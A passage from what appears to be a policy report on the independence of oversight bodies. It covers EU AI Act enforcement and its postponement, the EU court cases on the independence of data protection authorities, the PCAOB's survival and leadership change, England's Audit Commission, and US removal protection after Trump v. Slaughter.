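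The postponement will also have effects after 2027, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The company can keep selling units of the same model. Each month of delay therefore adds to the number of systems that may never have to comply, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

National governments weakened this oversight chain without dismissing anyone or cutting a budget. Most failed to complete their part of it, and their ministers in the Council then helped pass a law that cited the missing authorities as a reason for delay. Nothing suggests they planned this, but a government that wanted to delay the AI Act could have done the same.

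The Omnibus adds some redundancy. Assessors already approved under laws on products such as medical devices can also check the AI requirements, if their existing approval covered certain conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The preamble describes this as an 18-month arrangement, which would end six months before the duties on products begin. The arrangement could help manufacturers that seek an early assessment, but member states will still need working notifying authorities by then.

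### The AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act at Union level. The Commission, the Union's executive, created the Office by its own decision in January 2024, much as the US Commerce Department created its testing center. Unlike the US center, the Office now has duties and powers set out in legislation, so the Commission could not abolish them without the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council.

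The Commission is solely responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2026, its AI Office has also been the only supervisor of two kinds of AI system. The first is a system built on a general-purpose model by the company or group that developed the model, with exceptions that include products under EU safety law, critical infrastructure, and systems provided by financial institutions, police or border authorities. The second is a system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

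For these systems, the Office can demand information, inspect and seal premises, order companies to give it access, and impose fines. It can also charge a company that obstructs an investigation up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027, so until then the Office can use its new powers over AI systems mainly to enforce the act's bans and transparency rules.

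Two provisions make it harder for the Office to drop a case quietly. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a violation and asks the Office to act, the Office must say within four months whether it will and, if not, why. It must also publish its decisions on violations and on binding promises from companies. But the duty to publish covers only enforcement decisions, so the Office could withhold a worrying test result if no decision followed.

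The Office depends on national authorities for part of its capacity. They must help with inspections on their territory, and may call in the police if a company resists. The Office can also borrow experts from national authorities that agree to lend them. In turn, the Office alone is responsible for supervising the largest developers' own systems, so those systems are supervised even if a member state has failed to set up an authority.

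The Office's own staffing is less secure. The legislation requires "adequate resources" for the Office, and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but neither gives a number. Funding and staffing are both subject to the Union's normal budget procedure. The Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but the fines go into the general budget, so it has no independent income to replace lost funding.

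*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) explains that a scientific panel of outside experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" that a model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can then classify the model as a systemic risk, which brings duties to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The Commission can also classify a model this way without an alert.

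The panel gives people outside the civil service a formal way to raise a danger that officials have missed or would rather ignore. It cannot classify a model itself, so its influence depends on the Commission's willingness to act. The developer can contest the classification and may take the dispute to the Court of Justice. This right to challenge guards against mistakes, but Novelli and colleagues warn that wealthy companies could use it to delay the stricter rules.

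### Should the AI Office be a separate agency?

Novelli and colleagues compare three arrangements: keeping AI oversight inside the Commission, giving it to an agency at arm's length, or dividing it between the two. They prefer the third because they think it balances the strengths and weaknesses of the others. The Commission has more control over policy and enforcement if the office is inside it, and less control over daily work if an agency is responsible.

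The argument for an agency is that the Commission also promotes European industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. A commissioner who feared a trade dispute could slow an investigation or move staff to other work. An agency's founding law could give its head a fixed term and limit dismissal. The Union has done this for the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees its own institutions. Under the rules in force when the Hungarian case was decided, only the Court of Justice could dismiss the supervisor, for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. The Omnibus gives the head of the AI Office no comparable protection.

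A separate agency would also take time to legislate for, staff and house, and the existing bodies are already late. It might be less independent than its supporters expect. Novelli and colleagues note that most EU agencies keep strong ties to their "parent" department in the Commission. Distance from political leaders can also reduce an agency's influence over decisions. The US center had little part in the decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6, whereas the AI Office is part of the Commission, which makes the decisions.

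The Union could protect the Office's enforcement decisions without moving it. It could give the Office's head a fixed term, forbid commissioners to give instructions on individual cases, and give the Office its own budget line. This would take less time than creating a new agency, but a determined Commission could still influence the Office through promotions and the choice of staff.

### Two standards of independence

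The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70*). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's privacy law, requires data protection authorities to act with "complete independence" (*CHAPTER VI*, as published by CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority). The accompanying rules differ even more than the wording.

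| Subject | AI Act, Article 70 | GDPR, Articles 52 to 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | No explicit ban | Members may not seek or take them from anybody |
| Staff | Enough permanent experts | The authority chooses and directs its own staff |
| Money | Adequate resources, with a report to the Commission every two years | Necessary resources and a separate public budget |
| Term of office | None set | At least four years |
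| Dismissal | No limits | Only for serious misconduct or no longer meeting the job's conditions |

A member state could therefore make a ministry department its AI authority and let the minister replace the department's head at will. Article 70 would still require impartial decisions, but someone would have to prove that a particular decision was not impartial. The GDPR removes several means of influence over data protection authorities in advance, so nobody has to prove that a minister used them.

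Data protection authorities also have a firmer legal basis. The Union's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights require independent control of compliance with data protection rules, so legislators could not abolish that control through an ordinary regulation. AI authorities have no such guarantee, and a second Omnibus could weaken Article 70 as easily as the first moved the dates. A government can reduce the difference by giving the AI work to its data protection authority, whose members already have the GDPR's protection against dismissal.

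Even the GDPR leaves governments some influence over data protection authorities through funding. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, has examined the influence of governments and parliaments on these authorities, including through their budgets. Giving an authority a separate budget makes cuts visible but does not determine the budget's size.

### The cases against Germany and Austria

The phrase "complete independence" comes from a 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR. The directive left most of the details to member states, so the Court of Justice had to decide what the phrase required.

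The first case, *Commission v Germany*, was decided in 2010. Some of Germany's regional data protection authorities, which supervised private organisations, were subject to state oversight. Bloomberg Law's *The Independence of EU Data Protection Authorities* reports Germany's argument that "complete independence" meant independence from the organisations under supervision. The Court held that independence also meant freedom from direct or indirect influence by the state. The mere risk of political influence violated the directive, because an authority might adapt its decisions in advance to what its overseers wanted, which the judges called "prior compliance".

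Because Article 70 of the AI Act does not contain the word "complete", a government could repeat Germany's argument and claim that the article requires independence from AI companies but not from ministers. The Court has not yet ruled on the question.

The German ruling also had a drawback. According to the legal scholar Peers (2014), Germany lost because it had provided for too much parliamentary accountability. An authority free of all political influence may be harder to correct when it is wrong, and voters have no direct way to replace its leaders. Courts can still review its decisions, but they cannot judge whether it is pursuing the right cases.

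In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the personal and organisational links between Austria's data protection authority and the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's office. Peers explains that the authority was formally part of the civil service, which could create an appearance of partiality. Independence therefore required more than freedom from instructions. By that standard, neither the US center nor the UK institute would qualify as independent, and the AI Office, as part of the Commission, would struggle to.

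### Hungary's removal of its commissioner

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection commissioner on 29 September 2008 for a six-year term. By law, parliament could remove him only by a two-thirds majority and only on limited grounds, such as a serious conflict of interest or a long failure to do his job. Privacy Laws & Business' *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was* reports that he conducted high-profile investigations before his removal.

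The government did not use the removal procedure. The transitional provisions of Hungary's new constitution ended Jóri's term on 31 December 2011. A new authority opened the next day under Attila Péterfalvi, whom the president had appointed for nine years on the prime minister's proposal. It took over Jóri's open cases and had essentially the same tasks. Data protection work continued, so the attack did not disable the office in the strict sense of stopping its function, but the government had changed who was in charge.

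Defenders appeared quickly. According to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's statement *The Hungarian data protection authority was conceived in sin*, one Hungarian institute had warned the government that the Commission would take action, and three organisations alerted the Commission's president. The Commission sent a formal notice on 17 January 2012 and brought the case to court that June. The European Data Protection Supervisor intervened in support of the Commission and paid its own costs. O'Donnell doubted that watchdogs had much incentive to defend one another, but the Supervisor did so here, perhaps because it served the Union and had little to fear from the Hungarian government.

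Hungary argued that independence protects an authority's work and does not give any individual a right to the job. It said that member states could choose how to organise the authority, and that a new model was an objective reason to change its head. It added that Jóri had not wanted to lead the new body, and that removing Péterfalvi to reinstate Jóri would repeat the alleged offence.

In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), decided on 8 April 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the first argument. It reasoned that if a government could end a term early, the threat of removal would encourage every officeholder to comply with the government's wishes in advance. A state could reorganise its data protection authority, but it had to let the incumbent finish the term or show overriding and objectively verifiable reasons for ending it. A new structure with the same tasks was not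 such a reason, and a national constitution could not excuse a violation of EU law.

Hungary objected that if the fear of dismissal can influence an official, the hope of reappointment or another public post can too. This objection went unanswered. The GDPR still lets member states decide whether members of their data protection authorities can be reappointed. A single long term would remove the hope of renewal, but a government could still offer a loyal official another post afterwards.

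### What Jóri and his office got back

The court ruled that Hungary had broken EU law and ordered it to pay the Commission's costs. It did not order Hungary to reinstate Jóri, compensate him or restore his office, because in this kind of case the judges decide only whether there was a violation. The state must then do what is needed to comply. Privacy Laws & Business argued that the judgment implied reinstatement, particularly because the judges had refused Hungary's request to leave Péterfalvi's term unaffected. But Jóri does not appear to have returned to the post, and his old office no longer existed.

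Jóri lost the last 33 months of his term, and 27 of them had passed before the Court ruled. Even immediate reinstatement would have given him less than six months in office. The Court can order a government to suspend a measure while a case is pending, and an early order could help a dismissed official with a fixed term more than winning the case would. The judgment records no such order here.

The Commission had also objected that the new law offered too many ways to remove the head of the new authority. Hungary amended those rules with effect from 7 April 2012, 81 days after the formal notice. Outside pressure therefore quickly improved protection for Jóri's successor, but Jóri himself waited more than two years for a declaration that he had been right.

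There is less evidence that such rulings deter governments. The German judgment was more than a year old when Hungary acted, and the judges said that nobody could reasonably have thought the removal lawful after that judgment. Domestic safeguards had not prevented the removal either, because a majority large enough to rewrite the constitution could bypass them. The Court of Justice was the only safeguard such a majority could not change, which is the main advantage of placing part of the protection outside the state.

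### Whether the same protection would cover AI authorities

The ruling against Hungary rested partly on the protection that Hungarian law had given Jóri. The GDPR later made such protection compulsory throughout the Union, but the AI Act did not. If national law gives the head of an AI authority no fixed term, the government could dismiss that person without cutting a term short, and the Commission would have to base its case on the AI Act's weaker wording about independence.

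Litigation is also a slow way to deal with governments that never set up an authority. The Commission can sue a state that misses a deadline in EU law. If a ruling on the August 2025 deadline came as long after the violation as the ruling in Hungary's case did, it would come in November 2027, a month before the postponed duties begin.

The Commission must also be willing to sue. It had no obvious reason not to sue Hungary, but it would have one if the body under attack were its own AI Office. Another EU institution or a member state would then have to bring the case. The Court also has no power outside the Union. It could not protect the US privacy board that an EU decision on data transfers relied on, and when Ukraine's government moved against its anti-corruption agencies, the Union had to use political pressure instead.

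## The overseers of financial auditors in the United States and England

Financial auditing is the closest existing model for the private AI auditing that American states have begun to regulate, because private firms do the audits and a public-interest body supervises them. Politicians in both the United States and England have tried to abolish their country's supervisory body, and in England they succeeded.

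### The board that inspects America's auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Any firm that audits American public companies, even from abroad, must register with the Board, pay it an annual fee and follow its rules. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), those rules can cover how a firm hires, trains and promotes staff, supervises audits and accepts clients. When the Court ruled, the Board could fine a firm up to $15 million and an individual up to $750,000, or permanently bar either from auditing public companies.

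The Board also inspects firms routinely and reports on what it finds. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so an audit firm has much the same reason to please its client as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. Inspection gives the firm a reason to be accurate anyway, as repeat measurements did in Gujarat. The Board said that its 2024 inspections had found fewer deficiencies in firms' work (Ho 2025, *SEC Chief Atkins Ousts Williams as PCAOB Chair Amid Regulatory Shift*). This is encouraging, though it is the Board's own measure of its success.

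Congress made the Board a private nonprofit corporation, so it can pay far more than the government scale and avoids the recruitment problem of the US government's AI testing center. Its five members serve five-year terms, staggered so that one term normally ends each year.

The Board depends on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates the securities markets, for almost everything else. The SEC appoints all five Board members, approves the Board's budget, and can alter the penalties the Board imposes. The Board's standards take effect only with the SEC's approval.

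### How an audit firm ended the members' protection

Congress had made Board members hard to dismiss. The SEC could remove a member only after giving them notice and the opportunity for a hearing, and formally finding that they had wilfully broken the law, wilfully abused their authority or failed without good reason to enforce the rules. The member could then challenge the decision in court.

A firm under investigation by the Board challenged this protection. After inspecting Beckstead and Watts, an accounting firm in Nevada, the Board had released a critical report and begun a formal inquiry. The firm and the Free Enterprise Fund, a nonprofit it belonged to, asked the courts to declare the Board unconstitutional. The federal government defended the Board, and two lower courts ruled in the Board's favour.

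In June 2010 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the Board's members had too much protection from dismissal. It had previously allowed Congress to put one layer of for-cause protection between the president and an official, but Board members had two, because the SEC could not freely dismiss them and the president could not freely dismiss the SEC's commissioners. If the president thought a member was neglecting the job and the commissioners disagreed, the president could not overrule them. The majority argued that this left the public unable to tell whom to blame for the Board's mistakes. European judges took nearly the opposite view the same year, when they ruled against Germany over its data protection authorities.

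The American plaintiffs failed to get the Board closed, because the Court struck out only the limits on removing its members and left the rest of the statute in force. The Board kept its powers, but the SEC could now dismiss any member without giving a reason. The Court also took for granted that the president could not dismiss the SEC's commissioners at will, an assumption that its 2026 ruling on removal has since put in doubt.

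### The attempt to abolish the Board through a budget bill

Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump term, called for the SEC to take over the Board's work, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*. Republicans in Congress put the idea into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package. The House Financial Services Committee approved the proposal on 30 April 2025, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The full House passed the package on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

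The sponsors presented the change as a merger, with the SEC taking over the Board's duties within a year of enactment. The Senate Banking Committee's *One Big Beautiful Bill* puts the savings at $771 million over ten years. But the bill would also have barred the SEC from collecting the fees that pay for most of the Board's work, according to *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate* (Flook, 2025). The SEC had set aside as much as $100 million for the duties, about a quarter of what the Board was spending. SEC chairman Paul Atkins expected to find the money, but Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, told him at a hearing that his budget clearly did not contain it. Unless the SEC could do the same work for a quarter of the money, it would have had to inspect fewer audits or inspect them less thoroughly.

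The plan failed because of a Senate rule. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome opposition, but a budget bill can pass with a simple majority through a process called reconciliation. The Byrd Rule excludes provisions from such a bill if their effect on the budget is incidental to their real aim. On 19 June the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who interprets the chamber's rules, found that the PCAOB provision broke this rule. Its supporters would have needed 60 votes to keep it and had no realistic prospect of getting them, so the provision came out of the bill.

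That was 50 days after the committee vote. The Board survived because a statute had created it, so only Congress could abolish it, and because Senate rules made that hard to do with a narrow majority. The US AI center has neither protection.

The same ruling helped several other bodies. The Banking Committee's proposals would also have capped the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, cut pay at the Federal Reserve and ended most of the work of the Office of Financial Research. These provisions also broke the Byrd Rule, according to The Trusted Professional, an accountants' newsletter. One party had threatened all four bodies in a single bill, as the common-fate argument would predict. But they also shared a defence that didn't depend on any of them, because the parliamentarian answered to the Senate and was applying a rule about budgets.

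### Whether foreign regulators protected it

Many companies listed in the United States have auditors in other countries, and the Board needs the cooperation of foreign governments to inspect those auditors. It has dozens of agreements for this purpose. The most difficult was with China. *Chair Williams to Depart PCAOB July 22* (2025) quotes the Board's announcement that under Erica Williams, its chair from January 2022, it had secured complete access to firms headquartered in China for the first time.

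The agreements gave the Board's defenders an argument against the merger. The SEC would have had to renegotiate them while learning to run inspections. A government that had agreed reluctantly could have asked for better terms. Until the new agreements were in place, American investors might have had to rely on foreign audits that no American inspector could check.

The Trusted Professional, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that many foreign regulators came to the Board's defence by asking American lawmakers to re-examine the plan. These regulators had little to fear from the US government, just as the European Data Protection Supervisor had little to fear from the Hungarian government when it intervened in Hungary's case. O'Donnell's doubt that watchdogs will defend one another may therefore apply less when they are in different jurisdictions.

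But there is no sign that their intervention decided the outcome. The parliamentarian had to decide whether the provision was mainly about the budget, and the Board's usefulness to other countries has no bearing on that. A group of academics and former Board members gave more relevant advice. Their letter to Senate leaders, CFA Institute's *Dismantling the PCAOB Through Reconciliation Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025), made the procedural argument on 4 June, 15 days before the ruling. Foreign support would matter more if Republicans tried again with an ordinary bill, because they would then have to persuade some Democrats.

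The agreements also did not protect the Board's leaders. Foreign regulators need the PCAOB to have the legal power to carry out joint inspections, and replacing its chair does not change that power. If anything, the agreements give the US government a reason to replace the people who run the Board rather than close it.

### The change of leadership

Williams had lobbied Congress to save the Board. Bloomberg Government's *Exiting Audit Board Chair Leaves Mark on Enron-Era Regulator* (2025) suggests this may have been among the most consequential things she did there. On 15 July 2025, less than four weeks after the parliamentarian's ruling, the Board announced that she would leave a week later, nine months into a new five-year term.

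Atkins said he had accepted her offer to resign, but a source told Ho he had asked for her resignation. Caroline Crenshaw, another SEC commissioner, called it a "compelled resignation" (Crenshaw (2025), in *Statement On The Departure Of PCAOB Chair Erica Y. Williams*). Under the old rules, Atkins would have needed a majority of commissioners to find misconduct or neglect to remove Williams, and nobody had accused her of either. Since 2010, the SEC has been able to dismiss a chair without such a finding, so a request to resign is usually enough.

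The timing may suggest revenge for the failed merger, but a disagreement over regulation is a simpler explanation that fits as well. Williams had set records for new rules and imposed the Board's largest penalties, and Atkins favours lighter regulation. Ho wrote that observers had expected the move and that it continued a recent practice of replacing all or most of the members when the SEC changes hands. Congress presumably staggered the members' terms to prevent any one SEC chair from choosing the whole Board. If Ho is right, the staggered terms had stopped working before Atkins arrived.

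The day after Williams left, the SEC advertised all five seats. In *Statement on Commencement of Appointment Process* (Atkins, 2025), the SEC chairman complained that the Board's budget had grown much faster than the SEC's although its mission had barely changed. Auditors also objected that a new standard on firms' internal quality control was burdensome and did not address a clearly stated problem, and critics thought the Board had fined some firms for inadvertent mistakes on a form. A new administration is entitled to act on such complaints, and the Supreme Court's ruling was meant to let it do so.

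On 30 January 2026 the SEC (2026) named Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at the audit firm EY, as chair. It also appointed three new members:

- Mark Calabria, then an associate director of the White House budget office
- Kyle Hauptman, then chairman of the National Credit Union Administration
- Steven Laughton

George Botic, the acting chair, was the only member to keep his seat. Christina Ho lost hers even though she had criticized the Board for regulating too much. Congress had failed to abolish the Board, but Atkins replaced four of its five members in a little over six months. Hauptman was not sworn in until 10 August, more than six months after his appointment, at the SEC (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in new board member*).

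### What fee funding protects

Under fee funding, an oversight body gets its money from the industry it serves or supervises instead of from the legislature's annual budget. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB, lets the Board collect a support fee from public companies and from brokers and dealers. In 2026 public companies are to pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers $25.7 million, together about 85% of the Board's budget.

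Because a support fee provides most of the Board's money, a congressional committee that dislikes an inspection report cannot punish the Board by cutting its funding in the next spending bill, nor does the Board have to wait for Congress to agree on a budget. The fee also keeps audit firms from controlling most of the money, because their clients pay it.

The SEC still has to approve the budget and the fee every year. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the government argued that this power, among others, already gave the SEC enough control over the Board. The Court disagreed, because the SEC could not supervise an individual member "if it must destroy the Board in order to fix it". In January 2026 the SEC used its budget power more precisely, approving a budget that cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' pay by 42% (SEC, 2026). A week later Atkins praised the incoming members for accepting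 salaries closer to "the ethos of public service". Lower pay can change who applies for the job, even though it doesn't make members obey instructions.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million | −9.4% |
| Support fee | $374.9 million | $306.0 million | −18.4% |
| Staff at the end of the year | 864 | 817 (planned) | −5.4% |

The cuts were moderate. The reduction was only 3.7% when measured against the Board's expected spending for 2025 rather than its budget for that year, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*. Most staff kept their salaries. The merger would have left the SEC with about a quarter of the Board's money, so the parliamentarian's ruling preserved far more capacity than the SEC later took away.

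Although fees fund the Board, it is still partly subject to the federal budget. The White House budget office decided that sequestration, a set of automatic spending cuts under a 2011 law, applied to it. This held back $20.6 million in 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*. The effect was small because the Board could use the $22.8 million held back the year before. The SEC also expects quarterly meetings on the Board's policy and budget, and quarterly written updates.

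Fees also have a political disadvantage. Atkins said that the support fee "functions as a tax" on the companies that pay it. These companies gain directly from every cut in the fee, while the investors whom the Board protects are numerous and mostly unaware of it. When general taxation finances a body, fewer of the people paying for it have a strong reason to want it smaller.

Funding the Board through fees therefore moved control of its money from Congress to the SEC. Such an arrangement protects an overseer well when the legislature is hostile and the supervising agency is friendly, but helps little when the reverse is true.

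### The Board's work in 2026

The new leaders have begun to change how the Board inspects firms. At their first open meeting, in the spring, they asked for public comment on the Board's priorities and possible changes to the inspection program. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that Logothetis wanted to consider greater use of automation and AI. He also reopened the quality control standard, which audit firms had disliked and the Board had already delayed, and asked which of its requirements were unnecessary. In June he set out plans to revamp the inspections, according to Cohn's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (2026).

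The Board has also lost experience. Barbara Vanich, its chief auditor, was due to leave on 15 July after 17 years (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB chief auditor to depart*). In August the Board was restructuring several offices and planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Vanich's departure may have had nothing to do with the new chair. The planned closure is more significant, because protecting investors is the Board's main purpose and the SEC said it made the new appointments to refocus the Board on that purpose.

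Enforcement figures are harder to interpret. Penalties in cases about the quality of audits came to $17.6 million in 2025, half the 2024 total, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. But 2024 was an exceptional year, and the 2025 total was still above the average for 2020 to 2024. Williams also ran the Board for more than half of 2025, so the figures for 2026 will be a better guide to the new leaders' approach.

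The PCAOB still functions, with more than 800 staff, the power to inspect and a large income. If its inspections become too lenient, the damage may stay hidden until a company with false accounts collapses. Even then, investigators may struggle to show that a stricter inspection would have caught the problem.

### The abolition of England's Audit Commission

England's Audit Commission oversaw the audits of councils and other local public bodies. It collected data that people could use to compare councils. It also appointed the auditors and set their fees, so a council could not choose a lenient auditor or offer a higher fee for a more favorable report. None of the American AI laws and bills goes as far in separating auditors from the organizations they check.

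Ministers announced in 2010 that they would abolish the Commission, and it closed in 2015. A statute had established it, so they needed Parliament to pass another to abolish it, which is only a modest obstacle for a government with a Commons majority. Procedure helped the PCAOB's supporters more, because its opponents controlled both houses of Congress but still lacked the votes they needed in the Senate.

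After the Commission closed, a company called Public Sector Audit Appointments took over appointing auditors for most councils and setting their fees. The auditors were private firms, as they had already been in many places. England no longer had a single public body responsible for the whole system.

The system later broke down. Only 1% of local bodies had their accounts checked, signed off and published on time for the financial year 2022/23, the eighth after the closure (Eichler, 2026, *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*). Local government minister Baroness Taylor said problems had "gone unnoticed until it was too late".

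The failure also impaired the work of the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government. Each year the NAO also examines the Whole of Government Accounts, which combine the finances of the public sector, including councils. With so many local accounts unaudited, it could not get enough evidence to say whether the combined accounts were right, so it issued a disclaimed opinion. By February 2026 it had done so two years in a row (National Audit Office, *Step change needed in government financial management*). In June it did so again, for 2024–25, and cited the crisis in local government accounts (Eichler, 2026, *Government accounts disclaimed again over local audit gaps*).

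These disclaimers strongly support the capacity claim about oversight bodies. Although nobody had restricted the NAO's powers over central government, it could not finish its work because other auditors had not finished theirs. Gareth Davies, the NAO's head, called English local government a "cautionary tale" and said that local taxpayers were not getting the most basic form of financial accountability.

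### How far the abolition was to blame

The late audits followed the abolition, but the National Audit Office's statement *MHCLG advances devolution plans with expansion of Strategic Authorities* attributes them to other causes. These are longstanding problems in the audit market, including a lack of capacity, and the need to audit increasingly complex accounts to higher standards.

More complex accounts and higher auditing standards would probably have caused delays even if the Commission had survived, because both add work to each audit, whoever appoints the auditor. After the Commission closed, another organization took over the appointments and fees.

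The Commission's abolition could have mattered more for the shortage of auditors. When audits become harder and riskier, some firms will leave the market unless they get higher fees, more trained staff or less demanding requirements. The Commission could see the whole system and could have warned ministers or changed its contracts early. After 2015, the company that appointed auditors could see that too few firms wanted the work, but it could not rewrite the standards or simplify the accounts.

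The closure therefore probably made the system slower to respond to a shortage that had several other causes. It is much less certain that the Commission would have prevented the collapse, since many other things could have contributed to it during the eight-year gap. Comparing England with Scotland and Wales, which kept their own public audit bodies, would be a better test than looking at the sequence of events in England. The present government has created a new central body, so it seems to think the lack of one was part of the problem. But its reforms also deal with the market and the accounts themselves, which suggests it does not think a new body is enough.

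### The Local Audit Office

The Local Audit Office opened at the beginning of December 2026. It will appoint and oversee the auditors of councils, police and fire bodies and set the standards those auditors must meet. It will take on these responsibilities in stages until April 2027, about twelve years after the Audit Commission closed.

The PCAOB could be restored much faster than the Audit Commission. A future SEC that wanted stricter supervision could appoint new members, approve a larger budget and put the existing inspectors back to work under the existing law. This is the main benefit of keeping the Board. But investors may go on trusting a weakened Board because its name and powers are the same, whereas everyone could see that the Audit Commission had gone. Judging the changes at the PCAOB early could also be misleading because, as in England, a system of audits can run for years on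 the staff, contracts and habits that an earlier overseer left behind.

Ministers will still have some influence over the new English office. They chose its chair, Bill Butler, though a committee of MPs endorsed him first (Eichler, 2026, *MPs back Bill Butler as Local Audit Office chair*). The Secretary of State can ask the office to examine authorities whose accounts are consistently late or inadequate. A minister could use such requests against political opponents in local government, but the office must publish a summary of its findings, which makes a baseless request riskier.

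Clearing the audit backlog will take longer than reorganizing the oversight bodies. In *Overhauling the local audit system* (2026), the housing and local government ministry (MHCLG) promises more proportionate reporting rules and a more sustainable market for auditors. It is still consulting until 8 February 2027 on when larger local bodies should have to publish their accounts for 2028/29 and 2029/30.

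## Nuclear licensing and the end of removal protection in the United States

Nobody may build or run a nuclear power plant in the United States without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which makes it a natural model for an agency that would license advanced AI. Congress tried to limit the president's influence over the NRC's decisions, partly by restricting the grounds on which he could dismiss its members. On 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect the members of a similar agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in this way. The NRC's protection is unlikely to survive the same reasoning.

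### How nuclear oversight works

Five commissioners lead the NRC. The president nominates them, and the Senate confirms them for staggered five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. By statute, the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

The nuclear industry also inspects itself. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, the companies that run American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that evaluates their plants. The institute cannot order a plant to close, and in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains that it depends on others for much of its influence. A company that ignores its advice risks trouble with insurers and with the NRC, which can shut the plant. The companies also have a reason to press one another, because a serious accident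 at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

The institute and the NRC show how oversight bodies can reinforce one another. The institute adds inspections to the NRC's own, and the NRC's power gives companies a reason to listen to the institute. A president could therefore weaken the institute indirectly, by making the NRC reluctant to shut plants. Insurers would then be the main source of outside pressure left.

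Private AI auditors could gain the same kind of force if a public body had the power to suspend a model. They might find it harder to get developers to police one another. A disaster caused by one company's model could hurt the whole industry, but AI developers compete for customers much more directly than power companies in different regions do, so they have more to lose by sharing what they know about safety.

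### Pressure on the NRC in 2025

For decades, an office within the president's budget staff had reviewed economically important regulations proposed by ordinary executive agencies. In 2025 President Trump extended this review to many independent agencies through Executive Order 14215. Another order set deadlines for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing decisions. Trump also dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson while the law still limited the grounds for removing commissioners.

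The administration wanted more nuclear power and blamed slow licensing for the lack of it. Delay costs companies money, since they pay for staff and capital while they wait, and a regulator with no deadline has little reason to hurry. Critics feared that, under a deadline, the NRC would approve designs before it had finished checking them. That danger grows when the president can also dismiss commissioners, because a commissioner who wants more time to study a design may have to risk being fired to get it.

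### The two dismissals at the Federal Trade Commission

The legal protection of independent agencies rested on a lawsuit over a dismissal in the 1930s. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted a more sympathetic FTC and asked William Humphrey, a commissioner his predecessor had appointed, to resign. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt fired him in a one-line letter two years into a seven-year term. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary.

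The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). It reasoned that the FTC exercised no part of the president's executive power because its work was mainly "quasi-legislative" (filling in the details of laws) and "quasi-judicial" (judging cases under them). Congress could therefore limit the president's grounds for removing commissioners. Over the following decades, Congress created many more agencies on this model.

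In March 2025, when the FTC had two Republican and two Democratic members, Trump repeated Roosevelt's move by firing both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused neither of misconduct or neglect, but told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter, whom Trump had nominated in 2018, sued. A district court ordered her reinstatement and an appeals court refused to suspend the order, since *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same agency and the same words in the statute. The Supreme Court suspended the order and took the case.

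Slaughter was out of office when the Court ruled against her, about 15 months after her dismissal, and the FTC had only two members, both Republicans. The law still provided for five seats, limited each party to three of them, and set seven-year terms. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented, cited the FTC to show that these rules depend on removal protection. A president who can fire members at will can get around the limit on his own party's seats by firing the other members and leaving their seats empty, and can end a long term at any time.

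### The case for presidential control

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion. He began with the Constitution, which gives the executive power to one president and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. No president can do this alone, so he needs officers to act for him. Because these officers use his power, Roberts argued, he must be able to remove them, or he would be responsible for people he could not control. Roberts found support in the debates of 1789, when the First Congress set up the executive departments, and in *Myers v. United States* (1926), which let a president dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

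The majority then applied this rule to the FTC. Under some 80 statutes, the agency issues binding regulations, judges cases itself and sues companies in federal court. The Court treated all of this as executive power and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

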